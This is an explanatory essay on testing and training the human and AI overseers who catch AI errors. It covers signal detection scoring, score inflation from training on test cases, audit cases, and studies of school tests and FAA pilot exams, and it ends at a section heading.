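# Using the same tests to train and to measure the people and AI systems that oversee AI

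## What an oversight test measures and why people train on it

An oversight capability test measures how well a person or an AI system, called the overseer, catches the mistakes of another AI system. The makers of the test assemble pieces of work, called cases, of the kind the AI system produces, such as short programs, medical reports or answers to questions. They already know which cases contain a fault, usually because they planted it themselves, in which case it is called a seeded fault. The overseer judges each case sound or faulty, and the makers score these verdicts against the known answers.

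Cases with known answers are also good teaching material. An overseer who practises on them finds out immediately whether a verdict was right, which seldom happens in ordinary work. Organisations are therefore tempted to use the same cases for both training and testing. Practising on those cases can then raise an overseer's score more than it improves their skill.

The test looks much the same for a human and for an AI overseer. *The Specification as Quality Gate*, a 2026 paper on AI code review, describes experiments that each used five Python functions with one planted bug per function. In one experiment the bugs were textbook errors, such as a wrong leap-year rule or a page count that is off by one, and Anthropic's model Claude found all five in every run. Other bugs broke industry conventions that nobody could infer from the code alone. One function divided insurance premiums by a fixed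 365 days where the convention uses the actual number. Another called for aircraft maintenance only when flight hours and flight cycles had both passed their limits, although either should have been enough. When a panel of models from different families reviewed code, detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model family and on how far the relevant rule lay outside the code. Five functions is a small sample, but the spread is wide enough to make any single detection rate for "AI code review" suspect, because it would depend mostly on which bugs the test makers chose to plant.

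An overseer can also score low for reasons other than lack of skill. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) names three preconditions for successful monitoring: the relevant information has to reach the overseer, and the overseer has to notice it and interpret it correctly. A reviewer whose screen hides the error log will miss faults they would catch if the log were visible. So the test measures the overseer together with the tools and time available.

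### Why regulators and employers want such tests

For human overseers, the demand comes partly from law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, has a separate duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, according to a legal talk summarised in *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues. Article 14 specifies no test procedure or pass mark, and it sets no standard for AI overseers because it concerns natural persons.

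*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways an auditor could find out whether a company complies. With a checklist, the auditor confirms that the overseer has been told about automation bias and adequately trained, and that a stop button exists. This takes little effort, but an auditor could tick every box for an overseer who has never caught an error. With empirical testing, overseers monitor a system for a set time while researchers record whether they detect wrong outputs, step in when they should and override bad decisions accurately. An oversight capability test is a compact version of an empirical test of this kind.

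The paper acknowledges that empirical testing takes expertise and money, that its results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and that nobody has settled how often to repeat it after a software update or a change of staff. Some requirements also lack a right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A test maker can be sure that a planted leap-year rule is wrong, but may struggle to produce a shortlist of job applicants that everyone agrees is unfair. The paper suggests combining checklists with empirical tests, using the tests where a checklist leaves the matter unclear. That seems sensible, and it may be unavoidable for automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine how hard it is to enforce a legal duty to be aware of this bias, and a test in which some of the AI's recommendations are wrong at least records what people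 do.

None of this is binding yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the stand-alone uses in Annex III of the Act, which include employment, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems that are part of already regulated products (Annex I) (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 14*).

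The technical standards are late as well. A company that follows a harmonised European standard is legally presumed to comply, so the standards will largely determine what "effective" means. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management, by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The draft on human oversight was open for public comment from 7 August to 7 October 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, gives the draft's table of contents, which lists a clause of less than a page on testing for automation bias and another clause on training material for overseers. *Human oversight guideline* (2025), from Spain's AI supervisory agency AESIA, offers practical recommendations for the interim. For now, an organisation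 that wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors has to build its own test.

### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose a company employs 40 reviewers to judge code that an AI system writes. It gives them all the same test of 50 cases: 25 contain a seeded fault and 25 are sound. (Faults are much rarer than that in most daily work, and the difference affects how people search.) Reviewer A flags 20 of the faulty cases and 5 of the sound ones. The hit rate, the share of faulty cases flagged, is 20/25 = 0.8. The false-alarm rate, the share of sound cases wrongly flagged, is 5/25 = 0.2.

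The company employs reviewers to catch faults, but scoring them on hit rate alone rewards flagging too many cases. A reviewer who flags all 50 cases without reading them has a perfect hit rate and is useless. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, a paper on testing people who work with AI assistants, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) conclude that a test must measure both whether people catch AI errors and whether they leave correct output alone.

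Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that grew out of the study of perception, combines the two rates. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to human overseers. The theory supposes that every case leaves the reviewer with some impression of wrongness. Impressions from sound cases scatter around a low average and impressions from faulty cases around a higher one, both in a bell curve of the same width, and the reviewer flags whatever exceeds a personal threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in units of the curve's standard deviation:

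d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share p of the area below it. Reviewer A flags 20% of the sound cases, so A's threshold is 0.84 standard deviations above the average for sound cases. A also flags 80% of the faulty cases, so the same threshold is 0.84 standard deviations below the average for faulty cases. A's d′ is the distance between the two averages, 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68. A reviewer who cannot tell sound cases from faulty ones has a d′ of zero.

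| Reviewer | Faulty cases flagged | Sound cases flagged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 of 25 | 5 of 25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.68 |
| B | 24 of 25 | 15 of 25 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| C | 25 of 25 | 25 of 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Reviewer B catches four more faults than A because B has a lower threshold for flagging code, but B is slightly worse at telling good code from bad. Whether the company should prefer B depends on how much harm a missed fault does compared with a needless second look, which d′ does not measure. The report should include both d′ and the threshold, because the threshold can change while the overall result stays the same. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) makes this point about AI assistance: seeing the AI's recommendation first changes how much evidence an analyst considers sufficient, and therefore the kind of errors the analyst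 makes.

Reviewer C's row needs a small correction because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction, which Peh and colleagues describe, adds one half to the count of flagged cases and one to the total, so 25 of 25 becomes 25.5/26, or 0.98. It would also lower A's d′ from 1.68 to 1.60, so a tester who uses it for one reviewer should use it for all.

### Reliability, validity and three different claims

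Reliability is how similar an overseer's score would be on an equivalent test. Reviewer A's 20 hits out of 25 give a 95% interval of about 0.61 to 0.91 for the long-run hit rate, and roughly 0.9 to 2.5 for d′, so we can't tell reviewers A and B apart on this evidence. Adding cases increases reliability at a diminishing rate. By a standard formula, a 50-case test with a reliability of 0.6 (on a scale from 0 to 1) would reach 0.75 with 100 cases. Peh and colleagues describe research on performance tests which found that people's results depend heavily on which tasks they get, so measuring one person reliably requires many tasks.

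Validity is the extent to which evidence supports a particular interpretation and use of a score, so a test can be valid for one purpose and invalid for another. To treat Reviewer A's result as grounds for letting A approve releases alone, the company has to make three assumptions: that A would do about as well on other seeded faults, that A would do about as well on the faults the AI system really makes, and that this level is good enough. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the others are right. A test made only of textbook bugs leaves out part of the skill, as the insurance and aviation examples suggest. A test can also measure something other than the skill. If the planted faults all have a recognisable look, a reviewer can find them without understanding the code.

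People use the same score to support at least three claims, and the evidence they need differs.

To show that an individual reviewer is competent, a test needs a defensible pass mark and enough cases to tell whether the reviewer is above or below it. With 25 faulty cases, a borderline reviewer passes or fails largely by luck.

"Our reviewers are at this level" is a claim about a group. Averaging the scores of 40 reviewers removes much of the individual luck, but all 40 saw the same 50 cases. If the test makers happened to plant easy faults, every score went up, and adding reviewers would not correct this. The company would learn more about the group by giving each reviewer a different set of cases drawn from a larger pool, although this would make individual scores harder to compare.

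To show that a course worked, the company has to compare reviewers' scores before and after it. Suppose their average d′ is 1.3 before a two-day course and 1.7 after it. The reviewers may have become better at finding faults, but the second set of cases may also have been easier, or the reviewers may have recognised some of them. To tell these explanations apart, the company needs two equally difficult tests, cases that the course did not use and, ideally, a group of reviewers who take both tests without taking the course.

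### How a test becomes training

Overseers need practice, and ordinary work gives them less and less of it. Gaube and colleagues argue that using AI reduces practice and removes feedback, which erodes the expertise needed to oversee the AI. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, responds to the same concern by arguing that rules should require a demonstrated ability to override the system and that employers should provide structured practice without it. Both the demonstration and the practice require cases with known answers, which are expensive. A company that has paid for 50 of them will find it hard to retire them after a single use.

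The most obvious way to train reviewers on a test is to have them work through the test cases, or close copies of them, with the answers at hand. Debriefing after a test also trains them on it, though less obviously. A reviewer who fails reasonably wants to know what went wrong, and a supervisor who explains the five faults the reviewer missed has taught five test cases. If many reviewers missed the same faults, the company may build a remedial course around them. The course then covers the part of the skill that the test samples, and perhaps little of the rest.

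Selection raises a team's average score without teaching anyone anything. If the company keeps its ten best scorers and moves the others to different work, the team's average on the existing results rises immediately. Part of the increase is real, because high scorers are generally better reviewers, and part is luck that will not repeat. If the test has a reliability of 0.6, a reviewer who scored ten points above the average can expect to score about six points above it on an equivalent test.

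The company can also tune the overseer's equipment to improve the score. It might try several screen layouts and keep the one with the best result. With an AI overseer, it might try thirty versions of the instructions or train the model directly on the test cases. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report that effective oversight can only come about iteratively, with test results feeding back into the design. That advice is sound, but each round also fits the overseer and the tools a little more closely to the particular cases in the test.

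Suppose that a year later Reviewer A retakes the 50-case test, after two debriefings, a remedial course and a new screen layout, and flags 24 faulty cases and only 2 sound ones. A's d′ has risen from 1.68 to 3.16. Part of the rise may be score inflation, the part of a gain that doesn't reflect improved skill, but we can't tell from the new score how large that part is. What does a test's score still show after the test has been used for training in these ways?

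## How practice raises a score more than the skill, and how to measure the difference

When American states attached rewards and penalties to pupils' test scores, the scores often rose much faster than the pupils' knowledge. *Toward a framework for validating gains under high-stakes conditions* (Koretz, McCaffrey and Hamilton, 2001) explains why, and researchers still build on its account. The explanation concerns how any test samples a skill, so it applies to code reviewers as well as to schoolchildren.

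### Test weights and inference weights

The account treats a test as a collection of performance elements. An element is any aspect of performance that affects the score or the conclusion people draw from it. For a code reviewer, the elements include noticing a loop that runs once too often, noticing that the code accepts whatever a user types, and finding the right button on the test screen. Write π₁, π₂ and so on for how well the reviewer does on each element, and ζ for the score. The score is some function of the elements:

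ζ = f(π₁, π₂, …, πₙ)

The test weight of element i is the partial derivative of the score with respect to that element:

λᵢ = ∂ζ/∂πᵢ

An element's test weight is the rate at which the score rises when performance on that element improves slightly and everything else stays the same. An element that never comes up in the test has a test weight of zero.

Each element also has an inference weight, which is its importance to the skill that people infer from the score. Koretz and Béguin (2010), in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, concede that organisations usually leave these weights vague and that they are hard to put into a formula. Assumed weights are enough for an illustration.

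Suppose the company's 25 seeded faults consist of 15 boundary errors, such as a loop that runs once too often, and 10 missing input checks. None is a race condition, a fault that appears when two parts of a program change the same data at the same time. If the score is the hit rate, boundary errors have a test weight of 15/25 = 0.6, missing checks 0.4 and race conditions 0. Suppose also that the company cares about all three equally. A reviewer then trains hard on boundary errors and input checks, and gets out of practice with race conditions:

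| Kind of fault | Test weight | Inference weight | Hit rate before | Hit rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary errors | 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Missing input checks | 0.4 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Race conditions | 0 | 1/3 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Score (average by test weight) | | | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Skill (average by inference weight) | | | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The score rises by 26 percentage points and the skill by 10, so 16 points are score inflation. When score and skill are both weighted averages, as they are here, the inflation has a simple form, with ωᵢ for the inference weight and Δπᵢ for the change in performance:

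score inflation = Σ (λᵢ − ωᵢ) Δπᵢ

If the reviewer improves equally on everything, the terms cancel, because both sets of weights add up to 1. A lopsided test can therefore work well for years as long as nobody trains for it. Koretz and Béguin argue that incomplete sampling does little harm when little depends on the score, because people who are good at one part of a subject tend to be good at the rest. Training for the test breaks this connection by improving the tested parts more than the rest.

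### Reallocation, coaching and memorisation

People who practise for longer, work harder or find a better teacher usually become more skilled, at least up to a point, so not all preparation inflates scores. Koretz (2015), in *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, distinguishes these kinds of preparation from reallocation and coaching, which inflate scores in different ways.

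Reallocation means moving time and effort towards the content that the test emphasises. The reviewer in the table did this by neglecting race conditions. The reviewer did get better at boundary errors, and the 0.90 measures that accurately. The error is treating the average over the tested faults as an average over all faults. Reallocation can be desirable if the reviewer had been spending time on faults that hardly matter.

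Coaching means teaching people to exploit incidental details of the test. Koretz gives examples from school mathematics. Over four years, New York's seventh-grade tests included five questions on comparing numbers in scientific notation, and four of them showed four numbers written as powers of ten and asked for the largest. A teacher could tell pupils to pick the number with the largest small raised digit, without explaining what an exponent is. In code review, suppose the program that plants boundary errors always changes "less than" to "less than or equal to". A trainer who notices this could tell reviewers to look for that symbol. They would find nearly every boundary error in the test without working out how often any loop runs, but they would miss boundary errors that take another form. Unlike reallocation, coaching makes even the score for boundary errors misleading.

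Memorisation is narrower still. A reviewer who remembers from a debriefing that the leap-year function is wrong on the fourth line will flag it on sight. Koretz and his co-authors leave cheating out of their analysis. Remembering a debriefing is hardly cheating, but it has the same effect on the score as a leaked answer. Reviewer A found four more faults on the retest than the year before, and the supervisor could already have explained all four.

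### How large the gap has grown in schools

Campbell's law, which the social scientist Donald Campbell stated in 1979, describes the general problem. The more people rely on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is meant to monitor. Koretz and Béguin quote the law but don't conclude that tests with consequences should be abandoned, because a system that uses them can do more good than harm even with some distortion.

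Researchers usually estimate inflation by comparing gains on the test that carries consequences with gains on an audit test, which covers similar content but which nobody has much reason to prepare for. In the United States, the audit test is most often the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of pupils' attainment. The comparison is unusually fair in Kentucky because the legislature required the state's tests to follow the NAEP frameworks. Two years after Kentucky began to reward and penalise schools for their results, fourth-grade reading scores had risen by about three-quarters of a standard deviation on the state test and not at all on NAEP. After three years, mathematics gains were about four times as large on the state test as on NAEP. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) reports that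 New York's average eighth-grade mathematics score rose nearly seven times as much on the state test in three years as it did on NAEP over the four years spanning that period.

Some of the difference between two tests can come from causes other than inflation, such as a curriculum that happens to suit one test better. Ratios as high as four or seven are hard to explain that way. Koretz also describes the earliest empirical study of inflation, a cluster-randomised experiment in which a district's third-grade mathematics scores overstated achievement by half a school year four years after it changed tests. The teachers felt strong pressure to raise scores but faced no formal penalties. Reviewers' scores could therefore be inflated even at a company that attaches no bonus or sanction to them.

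A company might also miss the problem if it relied on the usual statistical check, which is whether scores on its test still correlate with scores on some other measure. In Kentucky, the correlation between the state test and the audit test stayed stable while scores inflated severely. This can happen because a correlation depends on how people score relative to one another. If every reviewer gains 20 points on the practised test and 5 on the other, their relative scores stay the same, and so does the correlation.

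Inflation on this scale requires a predictable test. Koretz reports that New York asked 12 questions in five years on one frequently tested standard, the use of percentages, and 11 of them took one of two forms. Test makers reuse forms because modifying an old question costs less than inventing a new one, teachers and parents protest when a test surprises them, and similar questions make it easier to compare results from year to year. Testing companies have also developed templates that generate interchangeable questions. A company that plants faults with an automatic generator saves money in the same way, and its trainers can likewise coach overseers on the kinds of faults the generator produces.

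### What people really learn from taking tests

Taking tests also teaches, so a rising score is not in itself evidence of inflation. In *Test-Enhanced Learning*, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) had students study prose passages and then either reread them or take one or three tests, without feedback, in which they wrote down whatever they could remember. The students took a final test five minutes, two days or a week later. Those who had only reread did relatively well after five minutes, but the repeatedly tested students remembered much more after a longer delay, according to *Repeated test-taking better for retention than repeated studying, research shows*, a report from the researchers' university, WashU. Psychologists call this the testing effect. In a separate review, Roediger and Karpicke (2006) conclude that a test can help later memory more than the same time spent restudying, even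 if people make many mistakes and never learn what they missed.

These students had to remember passages they had already read, while a reviewer has to find faults in new code. The testing effect is therefore good evidence that reviewers will retain what a test makes them recall, but much weaker evidence that they will get better at finding other kinds of fault. Retention can still be very useful, because a reviewer who misses the fault in the aircraft maintenance function and is then corrected learns a real industry rule and can recognise breaches of it in other aviation programs.

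People who take a test twice also gain for reasons that have little to do with learning the skill or exploiting the test. The second time, they know where the buttons are, understand what counts as a fault and are less nervous. These gains can make the score more accurate. Koretz accepts that coaching may be desirable when a test's format is so unfamiliar that people would otherwise score below their ability, as when a reviewer loses ten minutes to a code viewer they have never used. If only those who failed retake the test, their scores will also tend to rise because some of them were merely unlucky the first time.

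All of these gains look alike in the total score. To separate them, the company needs cases that require the same skill but that the training could not have targeted.

### Audit cases

Koretz and Béguin propose placing audit cases inside the ordinary test. They see drawbacks in a separate audit test: a suitable one often doesn't exist, its scores are on a different scale, and people who know it has no consequences may not try. Reviewers give an audit case hidden among ordinary cases the same effort as the rest. If they improve much more on the ordinary cases than on the audit cases, part of the improvement is probably inflation.

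A content audit tests something that matters to the skill but is missing from the ordinary cases, such as a race condition for the company's reviewers. A style audit tests familiar content in an unfamiliar form, such as a boundary error caused by a wrong starting value instead of the usual altered comparison sign. Content audits check for reallocation and style audits check for coaching, so a test maker who expects both needs both kinds of audit.

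To write audit cases, test makers have to decide what skill the score is meant to represent. Koretz and Béguin give an example of how this goes wrong. A panel advising on NAEP decided that any growth on NAEP should count as confirmation of the growth on state tests, partly because the two tests differ in format. But if a different format is enough to make the gains disappear, the pupils had not learnt much mathematics. A company would make the same mistake if it excused its reviewers' poor results on audit cases because the bugs looked different from the ones in the course.

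The test makers then look for patterns in past versions of the test and in the training materials, because the materials show which patterns trainers have noticed. They can find repetitions fairly easily by comparing old cases, but omissions are harder to find because someone has to keep in mind everything the test could have included.

A difficulty arises if the company adds audit cases only after training has begun. Suppose reviewers catch 85% of faults in ordinary cases and 68% in new audit cases. The ordinary results may be inflated, or the audit cases may simply be harder, and nothing in that round of results can separate the two explanations. Anchor cases, which test makers repeat across versions to put scores on one scale, do not help if training has made them easier too. The five designs that Koretz and Béguin describe are mostly different ways of dealing with this:

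| Design | When audit cases enter the test | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| IIS (initial, static) | In the first round, with the same cases in later rounds | There is a baseline from before any training | Test makers must guess which patterns people will exploit, and reviewers may come to know the audit cases |
| IID (initial, dynamic) | Several sets in the first round, then a different set in each later round | There is a baseline, and each set gets less exposure | It takes more audit cases, and more varied ones |
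| PIN (post hoc) | After two or more rounds | Test makers can target patterns that trainers actually use | Without a baseline, the total inflation up to that point remains unknown |
| IPIN (initial and post hoc) | One set at the start and another later | The early set connects the later one to the baseline | It takes up the most room, and the early set must have stayed free of inflation |
| PIEC (post hoc, external) | Later, while outsiders take ordinary and audit cases together | People who never trained on the test show which cases are harder | Outsiders may have different backgrounds or make little effort |

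A company building its first test can include audit cases from the start, which few school systems could do, and the IID design seems the best fit. If the test already exists, new reviewers who have not yet taken the course could serve as the outsiders in a PIEC design.

Test makers without a baseline or outsiders can still compare groups. Kentucky reused some questions from year to year, and researchers asked whether the schools with the largest gains did relatively worse on new questions than on reused ones. They found a modest relationship in three of four mathematics comparisons and none in reading. The new questions were not written to check for inflation and resembled the old ones, so the comparison probably missed some of it.

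### What happened when New York tried it

In three studies with New York's mathematics tests in three grades, Koretz and colleagues tested whether audit questions could detect score inflation. They already knew from the comparison with NAEP that the inflation was severe.

In Study A, the researchers put six audit questions into the forms of a statewide field test, which the state used to try out new questions on random samples of pupils. The samples were small, and pupils may not have tried hard because the field test didn't count. Study B avoided both problems by placing audit questions in the real tests, but the state allowed at most four per form. Study C used questions that officials had added when they lengthened the state's own tests. These questions covered standards that earlier tests had never covered, so the researchers treated them as content audits. This gave them very large samples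 of pupils and more audit questions per pupil, but they could not choose the questions.

None of the studies had the baseline needed to interpret the raw gap between scores on ordinary and audit questions, so the researchers compared the gap across groups of students. Earlier research had shown that teachers concentrate on "bubble students", who scored just below the pass mark the previous year and whose improvement would help the school most. If audit questions detect test preparation, these students should have a larger gap than others.

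In many of the trials they did, and the gap was also related to school poverty, which earlier studies had linked to heavier test preparation. Several others found no relationship. The researchers describe their designs as severely biased towards finding nothing. Studies A and B had few audit questions per pupil. In Study A, weak motivation may also have blurred the results, and many pupils scored too close to the top of the ordinary test for it to register differences between them. Positive results under these conditions are encouraging, but they show only that audit questions can detect the direction of an effect, not that a handful of audit cases can measure its size, let alone for 40 people.

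### Objections to audit cases

In *Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments*, a critical comment on Koretz and Béguin's proposal, Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick (2010) bring up computerised adaptive testing, in which a computer chooses each person's next question based on their answers so far. Such a test already needs a large and varied pool of questions to remain secure. If predictability is the problem, making the whole test unpredictable might remove the need for separate audit cases. Koretz and Béguin had considered this and thought it impractical, because test makers would have to write far more questions and would struggle to compare scores from year to year. Their objection is weaker for code review than for school mathematics if AI systems can easily produce varied faulty programs, although someone still has to make sure that the variety is real and that each program contains the intended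 fault and no others.

Briggs (2010) makes a different recommendation in the title of *Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items*. A company could follow it by randomly choosing which reviewers take a course first, and then testing everyone. This shows whether the course caused an improvement. But if both groups are tested only on the kind of case practised in the course, it cannot show whether the improvement extends to anything else. The company learns the most by combining the two proposals and giving audit cases to both a trained group and an untrained group.

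*Source of Lake Wobegon [updated]*, an article in an education journal, instead attributes score inflation to lax test security, regardless of the stakes. If that is right, the main problem is memorisation and leaked answers. Comparing reviewers' results on old cases, new cases from the same template, and audit cases can help to test this explanation. If reviewers do well on old cases but badly on new ones, they have probably memorised the old ones, and tighter security would help. If they do well on both but badly on audit cases, the training has been too narrow, and tighter security would not fix it.

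The most important practical objection may be that so few people have tried audit questions. In a 2020 blog post quoted by Nonpartisan Education Review, Koretz wrote that redesigns of this sort "have sparked little additional research and have not affected practice". The theory is still in use, however. *Test-Based Accountability in K–12 Education* (Ho and Polikoff, 2025), a chapter of the handbook *Educational Measurement*, adopts a later version of the 2001 framework and extends it to the many kinds of score that schools now report.

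### Estimating the inflation

Suppose the company gives its 40 reviewers a test before and after a course. Each time, every reviewer judges 15 faulty cases of the kind used in the course and 10 faulty audit cases, along with sound cases of both kinds. The hit rate rises from 60% to 85% on the kind of case used in the course, but only from 60% to 68% on the audit cases.

The simplest estimate treats the improvement on audit cases, 68 − 60 = 8 points, as the real gain. Scores on the practised cases rose by 25 points, so the estimated inflation is 25 − 8 = 17 points, about two-thirds of the apparent progress.

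How precise is this? Forty reviewers with 10 faulty audit cases each make 400 judgements. If these were independent, the standard error of the hit rate after the course would be

√(0.68 × 0.32 / 400) = 0.023

or 2.3 points. The hit rate before the course has a standard error of 2.4 points, calculated in the same way, and the gain combines the two: √(2.3² + 2.4²) ≈ 3.4 points. A 95% interval for the real gain would run from about 1 to 15 points.

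The judgements are not independent, however. Ten judgements by the same reviewer tend to agree, because some reviewers are better than others. Forty judgements of the same case tend to agree even more awkwardly. If one audit case happens to be very obscure, nearly everyone misses it, and the fortieth miss adds almost nothing to what the company already knew. Statisticians call this clustering. Suppose that differences between reviewers account for a tenth of the variation in the judgements and differences between cases for another tenth. The squared standard error after the course is then

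0.68 × 0.32 × (0.1/40 + 0.1/10 + 0.8/400) = 0.0032

which gives a standard error of 5.6 points. The largest term in the brackets is 0.1/10, and it would remain the same if the company tested a thousand reviewers. Only more audit cases can reduce it. The next table assumes that the company uses new audit cases in each round, and that each reviewer's general ability stays the same and so cancels out of the gain, except in the first row:

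| Audit cases in each round | Standard error of hit rate after the course | Standard error of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| All 400 judgements independent | 2.3 points | 3.4 points |
| The same 10 cases for all 40 reviewers | 5.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 100 cases, each judged by 4 reviewers | 3.5 points | 3.7 points |

With the same 10 cases for everyone, the real gain could be anywhere from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 22. With 100 cases, the range narrows to a gain of 1 to 15 points, and no reviewer has to do any extra work. If the practised cases are the same in both rounds, the inflation estimate of 17 points then has a standard error of about 4.3 and an interval of roughly 9 to 25. So the company can be fairly confident that there is inflation, but it knows much less about how much its reviewers have really improved.

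The calculation depends mainly on whether the two kinds of case were equally difficult at the start. The company checked this before the course and found that reviewers caught 60% of the faults in both. If it had introduced the audit cases only afterwards, it would have had to guess their starting rate. If reviewers would originally have caught 55% of the audit faults, the real gain would be 13 points and the inflation 12. If they would have caught 65%, the real gain would be 3 points and the inflation 22. The starting rates should also match because a rise from 60% to 68% is not necessarily the same improvement as a rise from 85% to 93%. Since the second round uses new audit cases, they must be as hard as those in the first.

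An increase in false alarms can account for the whole gain. Suppose reviewers wrongly flagged 20% of the sound audit cases before the course and 27% after it. Their sensitivity, d′, was z(0.60) − z(0.20) = 1.10 before the course and z(0.68) − z(0.27) = 1.08 after it. They are no better at telling faulty code from sound code, and the eight-point "real gain" comes from a lower threshold for flagging. The company should therefore include sound cases in the audits and repeat the whole comparison in d′.

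Scores on the audit cases must not be inflated either. If the trick that reviewers learnt in the course works on some of those cases, the real gain is smaller than 8 points. The real gain could also be larger, since an unusual-looking case may confuse a reviewer who has the skill to solve it.

Whether the real gain is 8 points depends on what caused the inflation. If the audit cases are style audits, which present the same kinds of fault in a new form, the improvement that disappears on them was probably coaching or memorisation, and 8 points is a reasonable estimate. If they are content audits, which test other kinds of fault, the reviewers may have really improved by 25 points on the faults they practised and by 8 on the rest. In that case, if the practised faults make up half of what the company cares about, the real gain is 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 8 = 16.5 points and the inflation only 8.5.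 To choose between these figures, the company has to decide how much each kind of fault matters, which means setting the inference weights that organisations tend to leave vague.

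## What professional licensing exams show when familiar questions are replaced

Just after sitting a real licensing exam, student pilots in California took another test, much like the company's comparison of practised and audit cases. *FAA Pilot Knowledge Tests* (Casner, Jones and colleagues, 2004), a NASA report, examined the written test for private pilots in the United States. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots, drew each test's 60 questions from a bank of 915. It had published its question banks since the mid-1980s, so students could study every question that might come up.

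Many pilot candidates seem to have memorised the answers. One question about planning a flight to an airport called Redbird had the answer 8 minutes, which students could remember by picturing a red bird flying a figure of eight. Another involved an airport called Addison, and the answer was A. The FAA's records from 2002 show that candidates took 73 minutes on average to finish the private pilot test, but the fastest took two. One flight-planning question asked how long an aircraft could circle over an airport closed by bad weather before it had to fly elsewhere. Candidates took nine and a half minutes on average to answer it, but one took six seconds.

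Nobody can do that calculation in six seconds, so these candidates must have guessed or remembered the answer. They may still have understood the subject, since a student could learn to plan a flight properly and then memorise the answers to save time in the exam. Casner and colleagues designed their experiment to test this possibility.

### What the student pilots could still answer

The researchers recruited 48 student pilots from flight schools around San Francisco. Most took the experimental test right after the FAA's, and the rest within three days. The test was anonymous and had no time limit. The researchers took some questions unaltered from the FAA's bank and changed others in one of four ways. Half the pilots answered 50 questions covering the first three changes in the table below, and the other half answered 20 questions covering the fourth.

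| Change to the FAA's question | Average on unaltered questions | Average on altered questions | What a fall would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same answers in a different order | No difference | No difference | Pilots had memorised letters |
| Slightly different wording | No difference | No difference | Pilots had memorised phrases |
| Same calculation or chart-reading task with new data | 87.9% | 73.8% | Pilots had memorised results, or could handle only familiar data |
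| New question on the same concept | 87.5% | 64.6% | Pilots knew the published questions better than the subject |

The first two changes applied only to knowledge questions, which ask for a fact or an explanation. Neither lowered scores, so the pilots had not simply learnt which letter or phrase to pick on those questions. The researchers did not shuffle the answers to skills questions, which include the ones where the Redbird and Addison tricks work. The 14-point fall on new data may therefore reflect both pilots who had remembered an answer and pilots who could read only the charts they had practised on. Both groups would struggle to plan a flight between airports that were not in the bank.

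The FAA's existing questions on wing flaps asked candidates to recognise that flaps allow a steeper descent without extra speed. The new question asked them to recognise that flaps also make it safe to fly more slowly when approaching and landing. Three flight instructors had to agree that each new knowledge question tested the same concept as the original and was no harder. The pilots' average on the new knowledge questions was too low to pass.

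The 23-point fall suggests that the pilots had learnt the facts in the question bank but not related facts, which is closer to reallocation than to memorising answer letters. The fall doesn't mean that the original scores were worthless, because a pilot who knows about the steeper descent but not the lower speed has still learnt something true about flaps.

The published statistics imply 95% intervals of about 7 to 22 points for the fall on new data and 14 to 31 points for the fall on new questions. These intervals account for differences between pilots but not between questions, and each pilot answered only about ten questions of each type.

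Casner and colleagues acknowledge that, despite the instructors' efforts, their new knowledge questions may have been harder than the originals or different in content. Some pilots may also have been unwilling to work through unfamiliar questions after a long exam. The researchers reply that even these pilots must have answered the FAA's questions from memory. This inference is reasonable for calculation questions, but an unfamiliar knowledge question may take more effort even for someone who understands the subject. The experiment also had no comparison group of people who had never seen the question bank, whose results could have shown which questions were harder. Aviation authorities in Europe, Australia and India did not publish their questions in advance, so student pilots from those countries could have formed this group, at least for questions that did not depend on American rules.

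Some knowledge has to be memorised. One common class of controlled airspace in the United States extends by default to 2,500 feet above the ground, and a student cannot work out that figure by reasoning. Casner and colleagues recommend that the question bank cover all facts of this kind, so that anyone who memorises it has learnt what they need. A company could treat industry conventions the same way because, unlike the ways a loop can go wrong, they can be listed completely. If its reviewers must know that insurance premiums depend on the actual number of days in a year, the company loses nothing by publishing a complete list of such rules and testing people on it.

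In July 2003 the FAA removed the question numbers from its published questions, began to shuffle the answers, and stopped releasing most skills questions. Candidates could now see a few examples of each type of skills question, but the real test used different data. Withholding the skills questions fits the experiment's results best, because shuffling had made no difference to the knowledge questions. Casner and colleagues noticed that candidates could still guess at all the skills questions and accept a slightly lower score, because these questions take a long time, each test contains only a few, and they count no more than the others.

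### The flight instructor exam of 2011

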